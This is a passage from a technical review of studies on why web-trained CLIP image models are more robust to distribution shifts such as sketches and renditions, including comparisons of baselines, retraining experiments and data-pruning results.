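The 51-point difference on ImageNet-R is much larger but harder to convert into effective robustness, because the two models score the same across all 1,000 ImageNet classes but may not on the 200 that ImageNet-R uses. The smaller number of classes probably also helps explain how CLIP could score higher on renditions than on ImageNet itself. Neither the choice of classes nor their smaller number could plausibly account for a 51-point difference.

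The advantage extends beyond this pair. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) plots the average accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP models on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and finds them well above the line for baseline models. ImageNet-A makes this average less reliable. It contains pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so networks no better than that model score close to chance on it. Taori and colleagues found that, above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. A single straight line therefore does not describe the relation, and comparing CLIP with a close relative of the ResNet-50 on these pictures is biased in CLIP's favour.

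### Which test set counts as the standard one

A more serious objection is that ImageNet accuracy, used as the baseline, understates the ability of models trained on other data. Training on ImageNet can raise a model's score on the standard test set through regularities peculiar to ImageNet, which don't help elsewhere. A model trained on other data gets no such boost, so β predicts too low an accuracy for it on the shifted test sets, and it appears robust merely because it never trained on ImageNet.

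Miller and colleagues' experiments on the ten-class pictures had already shown a sign of this. CLIP models tested zero-shot were slightly above the line, but networks trained on ImageNet, also applied without any training on the ten-class data, were further above it. The ImageNet networks' advantage is hard to attribute to the variety of web data.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned pictures, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. The CLIP models looked more robust when the baseline was accuracy on ImageNet, but the ranking reversed when the baseline was accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures.

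Their remedy is to use both test sets. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on held-out web pictures, the expected accuracy on the shifted set becomes

logit(β(x, y)) = wₓ · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b,

which describes a plane instead of a line. The web pictures had no class labels, so Shi and colleagues assigned them automatically by looking for ImageNet class names in the captions. To estimate the plane, they trained models on ImageNet alone, on web data alone and on mixtures of the two.

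The table gives the average effective robustness, in percentage points, of two groups of CLIP models trained on LAION data. Shi and colleagues trained the first group on 15 million image–caption pairs and downloaded the second from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and releases CLIP-type models.

| Shifted test set | Own models, ImageNet baseline | Own models, both baselines | OpenCLIP, ImageNet baseline | OpenCLIP, both baselines |
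|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.42 | −0.03 | 4.70 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 | 39.80 | 7.49 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 | 38.92 | −1.31 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 | 6.94 | −1.35 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 | 22.59 | 1.30 |

For the models trained on YFCC, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.77 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are generally no more robust than standard classifiers after controlling for accuracy on both kinds of training data.

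The OpenCLIP columns are the better test because those models played no part in fitting the plane. Shi and colleagues' own models did, which pulls their average towards zero. The OpenCLIP models' advantage still nearly disappeared, except on ImageNet-R, where 7.49 points remained. The plane also fits far better than the line. Across the ImageNet, LAION and mixed models, it accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, compared with 22% for the line.

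But the correction may remove some of the effect it is meant to measure. Shi and colleagues assume that ImageNet and the web collections are closer to each other than to the shifted sets, since both consist largely of ordinary pictures from the web. If LAION includes many drawings, its held-out test set may include them too. A model that learns to recognise drawings would then score higher on the second baseline, so the plane would predict a higher score on ImageNet-Sketch, and the model's effective robustness would fall although it handles sketches just as well as before. Someone who needs to classify sketches would still be much better off with the web-trained model. On this reading, the disappearing advantage means that a model does about as well on sketches as its performance on its own kind of data would suggest.

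The method also requires knowing what data a model was trained on. The training data for OpenAI's original models are private, so the method cannot show how much of those models' advantage would remain.

### Subgroups inside the average

Both baselines are averages over a whole test set, and an average can rise while accuracy on an important subgroup falls. Suppose a shifted set contains 900 ordinary pictures and 100 of cows on sand. A weaker model gets 60% of the ordinary pictures and 50% of the cows right, or 59% overall. A stronger model that relies more on backgrounds gets 72% and 30%, or 67.8% overall. The two models fit a rising line, although the stronger one is much worse on cows.

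Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that this happens in real benchmarks. They find that the line, which researchers have often taken as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, is often a product of pooling very different examples. Their method, OODSelect, searches the shifted set for groups of examples on which the usual relation does not hold. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting, tested them on another, and looked for examples that the most accurate models in the first setting tended to get wrong. The researchers separated out the examples that models most often misclassified, so that they would not mistake hard pictures for evidence of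 a spurious correlation.

Salaudeen and colleagues report that the groups they found are semantically coherent, meaning that their members have something recognisable in common. This matters because a search through thousands of examples could find some group that fits by chance. The models in the search learned from the first setting's data, so the finding does not measure how CLIP does on such groups. It is a criticism of average scores in general, and it means that a CLIP model could be far above the line on average and still fail on a coherent group of pictures.

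There is also a theoretical reason to expect reversals. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data and irrelevant "nuisance" features can together be enough to make standard and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. A model that memorises noise, much as Holstege and colleagues' linear classifier memorised exceptions, can score better on data from the same source while its predictions on other data get worse.

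### What separates the two models

Subject to these doubts about the baseline, the comparisons from 2021 to 2023 show that web-trained models were far more accurate on several shifted sets than ImageNet models with similar ImageNet scores. They don't show why, because the two models OpenAI compared differed in architecture, training objective, and the amount and content of their training data, and only one had trained on ImageNet. The data are the leading candidate. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet pictures roughly followed the same line as ordinary classifiers.

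It is also unclear from the scores whether the test conditions were new to the web-trained models. Sketches are unfamiliar to a network trained only on ImageNet's photographs, but may be familiar to one trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the "shifted" sets may no longer be shifted for such a model. CLIP's score on ImageNet-Sketch may therefore measure performance on a familiar kind of image.

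## Retraining experiments that change one factor at a time

To find out what makes CLIP models more robust, researchers have trained new models that differ from one another in fewer ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* tests five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the size of the training set, the distribution of the training images, language in training, language at test time, and the contrastive loss CLIP uses to match images with captions. It leaves out architecture because OpenAI had already found that architecture did not affect the robustness of its CLIP models.

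Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of the effect. Some of the comparisons behind this conclusion are much stronger evidence than others.

### Size, prompts and the contrastive loss

On training set size, Fang and colleagues rely mostly on Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues, who found that training on less of the same data leaves a model on the same line. Fang and colleagues' own smaller training runs gave similar results. A CLIP model trained on 30% of a set of captioned ImageNet photographs scored 10.8% on ImageNet and 8.6% on ImageNet-V2, while one trained on the whole set scored 31.5% and 24.0%. At those ImageNet accuracies, the line for ordinary ImageNet models predicts about 8.3% and 23.4% on ImageNet-V2, so effective robustness hardly changed while accuracy nearly tripled.

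This applies only to more data of the same kind. A larger sample of the web could also include new conditions, such as cows in settings that appear once in a hundred million pictures. On the usual test sets, any gain from these new conditions seems small. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) points out that CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's models, which were trained on 400 million.

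At test time, the model uses language in the form of prompts, the phrases that stand for the classes. Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred tests with different prompts. They used standard templates, bare class names or random words around the names, and varied the number of templates and synonyms. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering the model's accuracy. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

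Random guessing can raise a model's effective robustness, as the scores from OpenAI's comparison illustrate. If the CLIP model in that comparison guessed at random on half of the pictures, its scores would fall from 76.2% to about 38% on ImageNet and from 70.1% to about 35% on ImageNet-V2. An ordinary model with 38% on ImageNet should get about 28.5% on ImageNet-V2, so CLIP's effective robustness would rise from 5.9 points to about 6.6, even though it would be a much worse classifier.

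To test the contrastive loss, Fang and colleagues looked at SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, three methods that learn from pictures without captions, broadly by giving similar vectors to altered copies of the same picture. Models trained with these methods on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness. A masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, did somewhat better but was still much less robust than CLIP. Fang and colleagues call the source of the masked autoencoder's advantage an open question, but the result suggests that the training method can make some difference when the pictures stay the same.

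### The same photographs with captions and with labels

A fair test of how training on language affects a model needs photographs with both captions and class labels. Fang and colleagues built such a set, ImageNet-Captions. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and an older release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. The researchers used these addresses to recover each photograph's original title, description and tags. After filtering, the set had 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. For 94% of them, the text includes the name of the ImageNet class.

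They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the captions, and the same encoder on the labels. When trained on all the photographs, CLIP reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label-trained model reached 48.7%, so the captions were a much less efficient way to learn the classes. The table lists the CLIP model between two label-trained models that used only some of the photographs, to allow a comparison at similar ImageNet accuracy. All figures are percentages.

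| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Labels, 30% of photographs | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions (CLIP), all photographs | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of photographs | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

On ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, CLIP scores between the other two, as expected from its ImageNet accuracy. It does slightly worse on sketches and slightly better on ObjectNet. None of these differences is close to the 51-point advantage that OpenAI's model had over a ResNet-101 on ImageNet-R.

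Half a million captions may be too few to teach a text encoder much, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on far more text. When they kept this encoder fixed, ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve. When they replaced the captions with phrases of the form "a photo of a payphone", accuracy rose to 50.5%, but effective robustness still did not improve.

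The experiment is convincing for these photographs, but captions could still help when the pictures are more varied. Xue and colleagues' theory is that captions help by describing details that vary from picture to picture. A Flickr title such as "Reflected Duck" mentions few of these details, and they vary less in a set of mostly ordinary photographs. Changing one factor at a time can miss an effect that requires both detailed captions and varied pictures.

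There is some evidence that training on captions instead of labels makes models more robust. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), which describes ImageNet-Captions as a low-diversity dataset, compares caption-trained CLIP models with label-trained models on controlled mixtures of styles, including clip art, paintings and sketches. The CLIP models were consistently slightly more robust. Their advantage was larger in tests of compositional generalisation, where models must handle new combinations of class and style. When a style was missing from training altogether, the label-trained models sometimes did about as well. The label-trained models also became more robust as the mixture of styles became more diverse, so much of the benefit of variety did not depend on captions.

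### Web pictures without a language model

Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, removing most of the language from web data on which CLIP is robust. They used YFCC-15M, about 14.8 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions. A CLIP model trained on it got 37.9% on ImageNet and an average of 19.9% under distribution shift.

Their alternative had no text encoder. They started with a network pretrained on the YFCC pictures using SimCLR, an image-only contrastive method. They then searched the pictures' titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names, and kept only pictures whose text matched exactly one class. This left 1,694,125 pictures, or 11.4% of the set, each with a rough label. After fine-tuning on these, the network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 18.8% under shift. Both models thus kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under shift.

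The image-only pretraining was essential for accuracy. In one set of trials with simpler settings, a network trained from scratch on the matched labels reached 5.7% on ImageNet, compared with 32.1% for one that started from SimCLR. The captions were also necessary because they supplied the labels. Fang and colleagues suggest that language contributes to robustness mainly by letting people assemble a large and varied training set without assigning every picture to a class from a fixed list.

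The YFCC experiment measures robustness relative to ImageNet accuracy alone. Most of the advantage of YFCC-trained CLIP models disappeared when Shi and colleagues also accounted for accuracy on web pictures, so it is uncertain how much robustness there was to explain. The comparison on ImageNet-Captions avoids this problem because both kinds of model learned from the same photographs.

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) partly replicated the finding about language on newer data. They trained CLIP and DINO, an image-only method, on the same 10 million web pictures with the same architecture and number of passes through the data. With linear probes, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNet-V2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. Captions did help to separate similar-looking classes such as car models, on which CLIP scored 74.7% and DINO 54.1%.

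ImageNet-V2 is a weak test of this claim because quite different web collections produce the same trend on it. Liu and colleagues also found that their CLIP encoder grouped pictures by type of object across changes in style, while their DINO encoder responded more to colour and style. That difference could matter more when testing on sketches and paintings than on another set of photographs.

### Six web collections and their mixtures

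If the source of the pictures matters most, different sources should produce different robustness. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with six collections of captioned pictures, each containing between 5 and 15 million pairs:

- YFCC, from Flickr;
- LAION, from pages across the web;
- Conceptual Captions, also from a range of web pages;
- RedCaps, from 350 selected forums on Reddit;
- Shutterstock, from the stock-image company's website;
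- WIT, from Wikipedia.

They trained CLIP models with the same kind of image encoder on each collection, and varied the amount of data and training to find the line that each produced. All six collections produced the same line on ImageNet-V2 but differed on the other test sets, and none was best on all of them. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps did best on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest on ImageNet-R. Careful curation did not guarantee robustness, since the Wikipedia collection did not always beat collections with little filtering.

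Nguyen and colleagues found that training on a mixture of two collections gave robustness between that of the two sources. When they combined 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, the resulting line lay between the lines for 15 million pairs from either one. Using all 30 million available pairs gave nearly the same line, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Models trained on a mixture of all six collections, with 2.7 million pairs from each, were less robust on each kind of shift than models trained on the best single collection for that shift.

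Their mathematical model offers an explanation. A linear classifier for two classes relies on a direction θ in the space of features. The standard and shifted test sets have their own ideal directions, θ₁ and θ₂. When the number of dimensions and the amount of data are both large,

probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ slope · probit(standard accuracy),

with

slope = ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / (ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ)),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how clearly the two classes separate in each test set. The amount of training data and the details of the training algorithm cancel out, which would explain why they move a model along its line without changing the line. Training on a mixture gives a weighted average of the sources' directions, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that the resulting slope lies between the slopes for the separate sources.

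For example, suppose ρ₁ and ρ₂ are equal and the ideal direction for sketches is 60° away from the one for photographs. A source whose direction matches the one for photographs has a slope of cos 60° / cos 0° = 0.5. A second source, whose direction is 20° closer to the one for sketches, has a slope of cos 40° / cos 20°, or about 0.82. An equal mixture of the two is 10° closer and has a slope of about 0.65. Models with 90% accuracy on photographs would then have about 74%, 85% and 80% accuracy on sketches, respectively.

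A linear classifier has to compromise because it has only one direction. A large network could in principle use some features for photographs and others for drawings, and so do as well on each as the better source allows. The networks in the experiment did not do this, but they learned from at most 30 million pairs. The theorem does not establish whether larger ones would.

The results are evidence against "more diverse is better" as a general rule. The union of YFCC and LAION includes every picture in either collection, so it covers at least as much as either one. Yet where the two sources differed, models trained on both were less robust than models trained on the better one alone. In the theoretical section, the count of surviving rules depended only on whether a combination of conditions occurs in the data. In actual training, the share of the data that shows the combination also matters,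 and adding a second source can reduce the share of useful pictures.

A mixture is still a reasonable choice when the shift is unknown, because it does better than the worst single source on each test set. A larger training set can also raise accuracy on both the standard and shifted sets, even if it makes the line relating the two accuracies slightly worse. Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating each source separately and taking more data from the better ones, instead of sampling at random from all available data.

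### Architecture, size and the choice of classes

In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) dispute the strongest claim in this literature, which is that almost nothing except the training distribution affects robustness. They compared more than 650 released models and trained over twenty-five of their own on JANuS, a new collection of images with labels and captions for 100 ImageNet classes. Their main measure is average accuracy on four shifted test sets. Unlike effective robustness, it can rise simply because a model is a better classifier.

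Feuer and colleagues' clearest example of an architectural effect compares VGG-16, from 2014, with VOLO, from 2021. Both networks learned only from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs and received pictures at the same resolution. VOLO's accuracy was 55.0% on sketches and 65.2% on renditions, compared with 25.1% and 36.3% for VGG-16. They say that the gain was out of proportion to the improvement in standard accuracy, and that some newer architectures no longer follow the line that Taori and colleagues found. Both networks are released models, so their training procedures may differ as well as their architectures.

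They also list model size and image resolution among the factors that can have substantial effects. In their controlled runs, larger networks were generally more accurate under distribution shift, but with about 120,000 training images or fewer, extra parameters could make results worse.

The comparison also depends on which classes are tested. Among the released models, those trained on captions had an advantage over label-trained ones on 100 varied classes. They had no reliable advantage on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes or on 100 dog breeds, at least when trained on fewer than 400 million pictures. One model trained on YFCC-15M classified 74.1% of ordinary pictures correctly for the varied classes and 8.6% for the dog breeds.

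Feuer and colleagues agree with Fang and colleagues about the role of language. A ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million labelled images matched the average accuracy under distribution shift of OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP model, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Good results on these 100 classes evidently do not require captions or enormous amounts of data. But the comparison favours the smaller dataset, because its makers chose images of those classes, while most of CLIP's training images presumably showed other things.

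Feuer and colleagues' evidence for the effect of data quantity is also partly evidence about variety, because their larger training sets drew on more sources. The baseline network's average accuracy under distribution shift rose from 42% with about 120,000 pictures to 51% with twice as many, 66% with ten times as many and 70% with twenty times as many. The smallest set combined ImageNet-Captions with some Flickr photographs, and the larger sets added pictures from OpenImages, LAION and YFCC.

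Some of their results suggest that the training data matter even when the architectures differ. A ResNet-50 trained on the smallest set had 87.0% standard accuracy and 42.4% accuracy under shift, while a vision transformer trained on the largest set had 87.8% and 57.6%. The architecture is unlikely to explain the 15-point difference under shift, because when both networks were trained on the same JANuS data, the transformer was less accurate both on the standard test and under shift.

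### Quantity and variety in pretraining

The experiments so far mostly replace one pretraining dataset with another. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) instead varied properties within a dataset. They pretrained networks on different versions of ImageNet and other datasets, then fine-tuned them on 129,809 wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The shifted test set came from cameras that were not in the training set. Miller and colleagues had already found that, at the same accuracy on familiar cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet are more accurate on new cameras than networks trained from scratch.

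The amount of pretraining data had the largest effect. Models pretrained on smaller random samples of ImageNet were progressively less robust. Pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth of the size of the fine-tuning set, still helped noticeably, but pretraining on 5,000 did not help.

Variety had little or no effect on robustness when the number of pictures stayed the same. Ramanujan and colleagues fixed the total at 60,000 pictures and found that using four times as many classes, with a quarter as many pictures in each, made no difference. They also trained networks to recognise 16 broad categories, drawing the pictures for each from 4, 8 or 12 narrower classes, much as "dog" might include few or many breeds. The number of narrower classes did not change robustness either. Pretraining on 600 object classes gave about the same robustness as pretraining on 400 animal classes, even though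 the final task was to recognise animals.

Some properties of the pretraining data other than quantity did affect robustness. Robustness fell slightly when the researchers merged ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 232 broader ones, and fell further with 17, although pretraining with even 5 labels was better than no pretraining. Computer-generated fractals helped less than the same number of natural pictures. Synthetic pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, worked as well as real photographs at 150,000 pictures but slightly less well at a million.

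The finding about quantity is compatible with the earlier result that training set size does not affect effective robustness, because the two results concern different data. Taori and colleagues reduced the ImageNet data for models whose standard test was also ImageNet, while Ramanujan and colleagues reduced the outside data that a model saw before it learned a different task. The benefit of more outside data seems to level off. After fine-tuning on the wildlife photographs, even OpenAI's CLIP models were on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet.

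These experiments tested only a limited range of variety. Even images of just four dog breeds show the dogs in many positions and places, and Ramanujan and colleagues say their result would not hold for a dataset that repeated a single image. They suggest that beyond a certain level of diversity, adding more brings negligible gains. Most of the evidence also comes from one task. In tests with several artistic styles, pretraining changed the line only for some pairs of styles.

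Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, also held the number of pictures constant, but studied robustness to class imbalance. Web collections are "long-tailed", with many pictures of some classes and very few of others. Wen and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a class depended less on how common the class was for CLIP models than for models trained on labels.

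The researchers traced part of CLIP's greater robustness to class imbalance to its training task. CLIP compares each picture only with the captions in its batch, and a batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions covers about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so pictures of a rare class are often not compared with captions for every common class. Label-trained models became similarly robust when the researchers made them choose among a random subset of classes at each step. More descriptive captions helped CLIP further.

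Wen and colleagues used LAION pictures whose captions matched ImageNet classes. They increased diversity by loosening the filter on these matches, which let in more varied pictures of each class. With the total fixed at about 450,000 pictures, models trained on the more varied sets depended less on class frequency. This is direct evidence that variety can help, but not that it helps under a distribution shift. A looser filter probably also lets in more pictures that do not show the class.

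They also removed all the pictures of some classes from ImageNet-Captions, or all but one. CLIP models trained from scratch on the remaining data failed on those classes. Models that used OpenAI's pretrained text encoder did far better, presumably because its training data had included those classes. At this scale, the CLIP objective alone did not make up for the missing examples, and the improvement came from a text encoder trained on broader data.

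### Changing the source is not the same as changing the variety

Fang and colleagues name "the more diverse training distribution" as the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Their experiments provide stronger evidence that the training distribution matters than that its diversity does. Although ImageNet and YFCC both draw heavily on Flickr, they differ in which subjects appear, how common each one is, how photographers framed them and how people selected the pictures. Among the YFCC pictures that matched ImageNet names, for instance, one class had 280,351 examples and another had one. Any of these differences could affect robustness, and the experiment does not vary diversity separately from them.

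A possible alternative is relevance, meaning how much of the training data resembles the shifted test set. This fits the results of Nguyen and colleagues fairly well. Shutterstock was the best source for sketches, and several of the Shutterstock captions they print as random examples describe vector drawings. RedCaps was the best source for ObjectNet's photographs of everyday objects, and it consists mostly of photographs posted by Reddit users. Relevance would also explain why mixing sources gives intermediate results.

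The two explanations lead to different predictions. If relevance is what matters, a model trained only on captioned sketches should do better on ImageNet-Sketch for a given accuracy on photographs, even though its training data would be less varied than LAION. If general variety is what matters, training on a broad collection with no sketches should still help a model with sketches.

Studies that vary diversity more directly get different results, perhaps because they vary different things. Adding subclasses made no difference to the wildlife task, while adding styles made label-trained models more robust to a change of style. This is what we would expect if pretraining data helps more when it is relevant to the test, since a painting is closer to a sketch than one breed of dog is to the view from an unfamiliar camera. Retraining on a web collection without the pictures that resemble a test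 set would test this more directly than replacing the whole source.

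## Retraining after removing styles or combinations from the data

Two research teams with some members in common retrained CLIP models on web data after removing some of the pictures that resembled a test set. Removing only the web pictures most similar to the test images lowered accuracy on sketches by about a tenth. Removing nearly all drawings, paintings and graphics lowered average accuracy on those kinds of pictures by more than half.

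### Removing the closest matches

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, began with LAION-400M and deleted duplicates and near-duplicates within it. This left about 200 million pictures and hardly affected the accuracy of a model trained on them. To measure how closely a web picture x resembles a test picture t, they passed both through the image encoder f of an existing CLIP model and took the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

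s(x, t) = f(x) · f(t) / (|f(x)| |f(t)|).

The result lies between −1 and 1, and pictures with a high similarity tend to share both content and style.

The more similar a test picture is to its closest match in the training data, the more likely CLIP is to classify it correctly. CLIP got 35% of sketches right when their closest match had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% when they had a near-duplicate. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, but only 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set.

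The team also retrained CLIP after deleting between 50 and 150 million of its 200 million training pictures. Accuracy fell much faster when they deleted the pictures closest to a test set than when they deleted pictures at random, while deleting the 100 million most distant ones barely reduced it. A model trained on the 100 million pictures closest to six ImageNet test sets averaged 50.7% on those sets, the same as a model trained on all 200 million. A model trained on 100 million pictures chosen without reference to the test sets averaged 43.7%. This is evidence that relevance matters, since the closest half of the collection was presumably less varied than the whole.

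Deleting 50 million pictures removes much more than close matches, so the main experiment used a narrower rule. For each test picture t, the team found the similarity of the closest picture in ImageNet's training set,

c(t) = max s(x, t) over all ImageNet training pictures x,

and deleted every web picture whose similarity to t was higher than c(t). Suppose the ImageNet picture closest to a test sketch of a cow has a similarity of 0.6. The rule then deletes a web sketch of a cow with a similarity of 0.8 but keeps a sketch of a horse with a similarity of 0.55. They also added ImageNet's own training pictures to the web data, so that the closest match to each test picture was equally close in both collections.

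For ImageNet-Sketch, the rule deleted 8,342,783 pictures, about 4% of the total. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.21% to 44.78%, while its accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set hardly changed (from 68.66% to 68.34%). An ordinary ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would get roughly 14% on the sketches, so the retrained CLIP model was still about 31 points ahead. The deleted pictures accounted for only about 15% of CLIP's original lead. For ImageNet-R, the rule deleted 5.7 million pictures, and accuracy on that test set fell from 72.9% to 69.5%.

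Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn more general features. But their pruning rule equalised only the closest match to each test picture in the web data and ImageNet, not the number of fairly close matches. After pruning, the web data still contained 8.9 million pictures whose similarity to the test sketches was more than 90% of the maximum the rule allowed, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. For a test sketch of a cow, the rule might have removed the closest matches from the web data but left thousands of slightly less similar pictures.

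The team did not claim to have removed sketches as a style. That would have required a very accurate classifier, and it was not obvious how the classifier should treat cases such as tattoos or small drawings on objects in photographs.

### Removing a whole style

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built a classifier to distinguish natural pictures from renditions. One of them labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Pictures that preserved fine texture counted as natural, even if they were grainy or watermarked. Those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Mixed cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm, counted as ambiguous. Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of the pictures, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

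The team used 13,000 of these labels to train several classifiers on top of a large pretrained CLIP model, then chose one to detect photographs and another to detect renditions. They set each threshold so that 98% of the pictures the classifier accepted from a validation set were correct. At its threshold, the photograph classifier accepted only 41% of the photographs in that set. The procedure extracted 56.7 million photographs (LAION-Natural) and 15.7 million renditions (LAION-Rendition) from the same 200 million web pictures, and left out the remaining 64% as ambiguous.

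The classifiers also showed that even after the earlier pruning for all six test sets at once, at least 6.4% of the web data, or more than 11 million pictures, were renditions. Pruning for ImageNet-R alone had removed only 2.4 million of the 15.7 million clear renditions.

The test sets needed cleaning too. Among 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-R, the team counted 22 photographs and 119 ambiguous cases. They also used DomainNet, a collection of pictures of 345 classes in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles called "quickdraw". About a tenth of the pictures they labelled from DomainNet's painting set were photographs. The team used the classifiers to remove such pictures. This reduced ImageNet-Sketch, for example, from 50,889 pictures to 34,564.

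They then trained CLIP models on different collections of about 57 million pictures. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on cleaned test sets, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---:|---:|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| LAION-Natural, with 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
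| Random sample of the web pictures | 36.99 | 39.58 |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. Generally worse training data cannot explain this, because the same model was the most accurate of the four on photographs. The difference was somewhat smaller on the original, uncleaned test sets (21.98% against 40.66%), presumably because some images labeled as renditions were photographs.

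LAION-Natural lacks both renditions and ambiguous pictures, but adding renditions alone was enough to restore accuracy (the two middle rows of the table). This suggests that the lack of ambiguous pictures did not cause the drop in accuracy. However, the random sample did almost as well with far fewer clear renditions, an estimated 4.5 to 7.9 million. The ambiguous pictures may have helped there, or renditions beyond the first few million may add little. The researchers also did not control which objects appeared in each collection, so replacing photographs with renditions changed the mix of objects.

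On unfamiliar photographs (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the unfiltered web data, so CLIP's advantage on these sets evidently does not depend on having seen drawings. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, however, the effective robustness of the LAION-Natural models was close to that of ordinary ImageNet models.

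These results fit the simplest explanation of why broad pretraining helps: a model handles a condition well because its training data include it. LAION-Natural has about 44 times as many pictures as ImageNet's training set and presumably shows cows in far more settings, but that variety among photographs did not make the models good at recognising drawings.

The low accuracy does not show that the models followed a spurious rule, because a model might also fail if it has never learned what a few pencil lines can represent. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that earlier work traced ImageNet models' trouble with renditions to a reliance on texture over shape, and they suggest that adding photographs does not fully remove such shortcuts.

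### Why the two results are compatible

The pruning rule deleted a web sketch only if it was very similar to a particular test sketch, so most drawings remained, including drawings of other objects and less similar drawings of the same object. Comparing the two experiments suggests that CLIP's accuracy depends a great deal on having the general style in its training data and little on having near-copies of the test pictures.

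Another experiment by the LAION-Natural team helps explain why removing some renditions matters so little. The team gradually added renditions to photograph collections of several sizes. Models trained on larger collections needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. With tens of millions of photographs, relatively few renditions were enough for good performance, and the pruned web data still had millions of them.

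A model therefore learns something from photographs that it can use on drawings. Even the 17.81% in the table is far above chance, because random guessing among the 200 or more classes in each test set would give at most 0.5%. But the team found that training on a few renditions improved accuracy on renditions more than training on many more photographs did.

The paper is inconsistent about the best mixture. Its main text recommends anywhere from one rendition for every three photographs to equal numbers of each, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives a range from equal numbers to three renditions for every photograph. The accuracies in the table above do not show which is right. Only about 16 million renditions were available, so a collection of 57 million could contain at most one for every 2.6 photographs. Both ranges are based on giving equal weight to accuracy on photographs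 and on renditions, so neither would suit someone who mostly needs to classify photographs.

### Larger collections and other networks

The largest training sets in these style-removal experiments had 57 million pictures, about a seventh of what OpenAI used for the original CLIP, and all the CLIP models had the same fairly small image encoder, ViT-B/32. Mayilvahanan and colleagues nevertheless expect the result to hold for larger training sets. They trained models on photographs only and on random web samples at five sizes, from 4 million to 57 million pictures. At each size, the model trained on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as the one trained on the random sample on most rendition test sets. They also cite earlier findings that effective robustness depends on the source of the training data rather than its amount.

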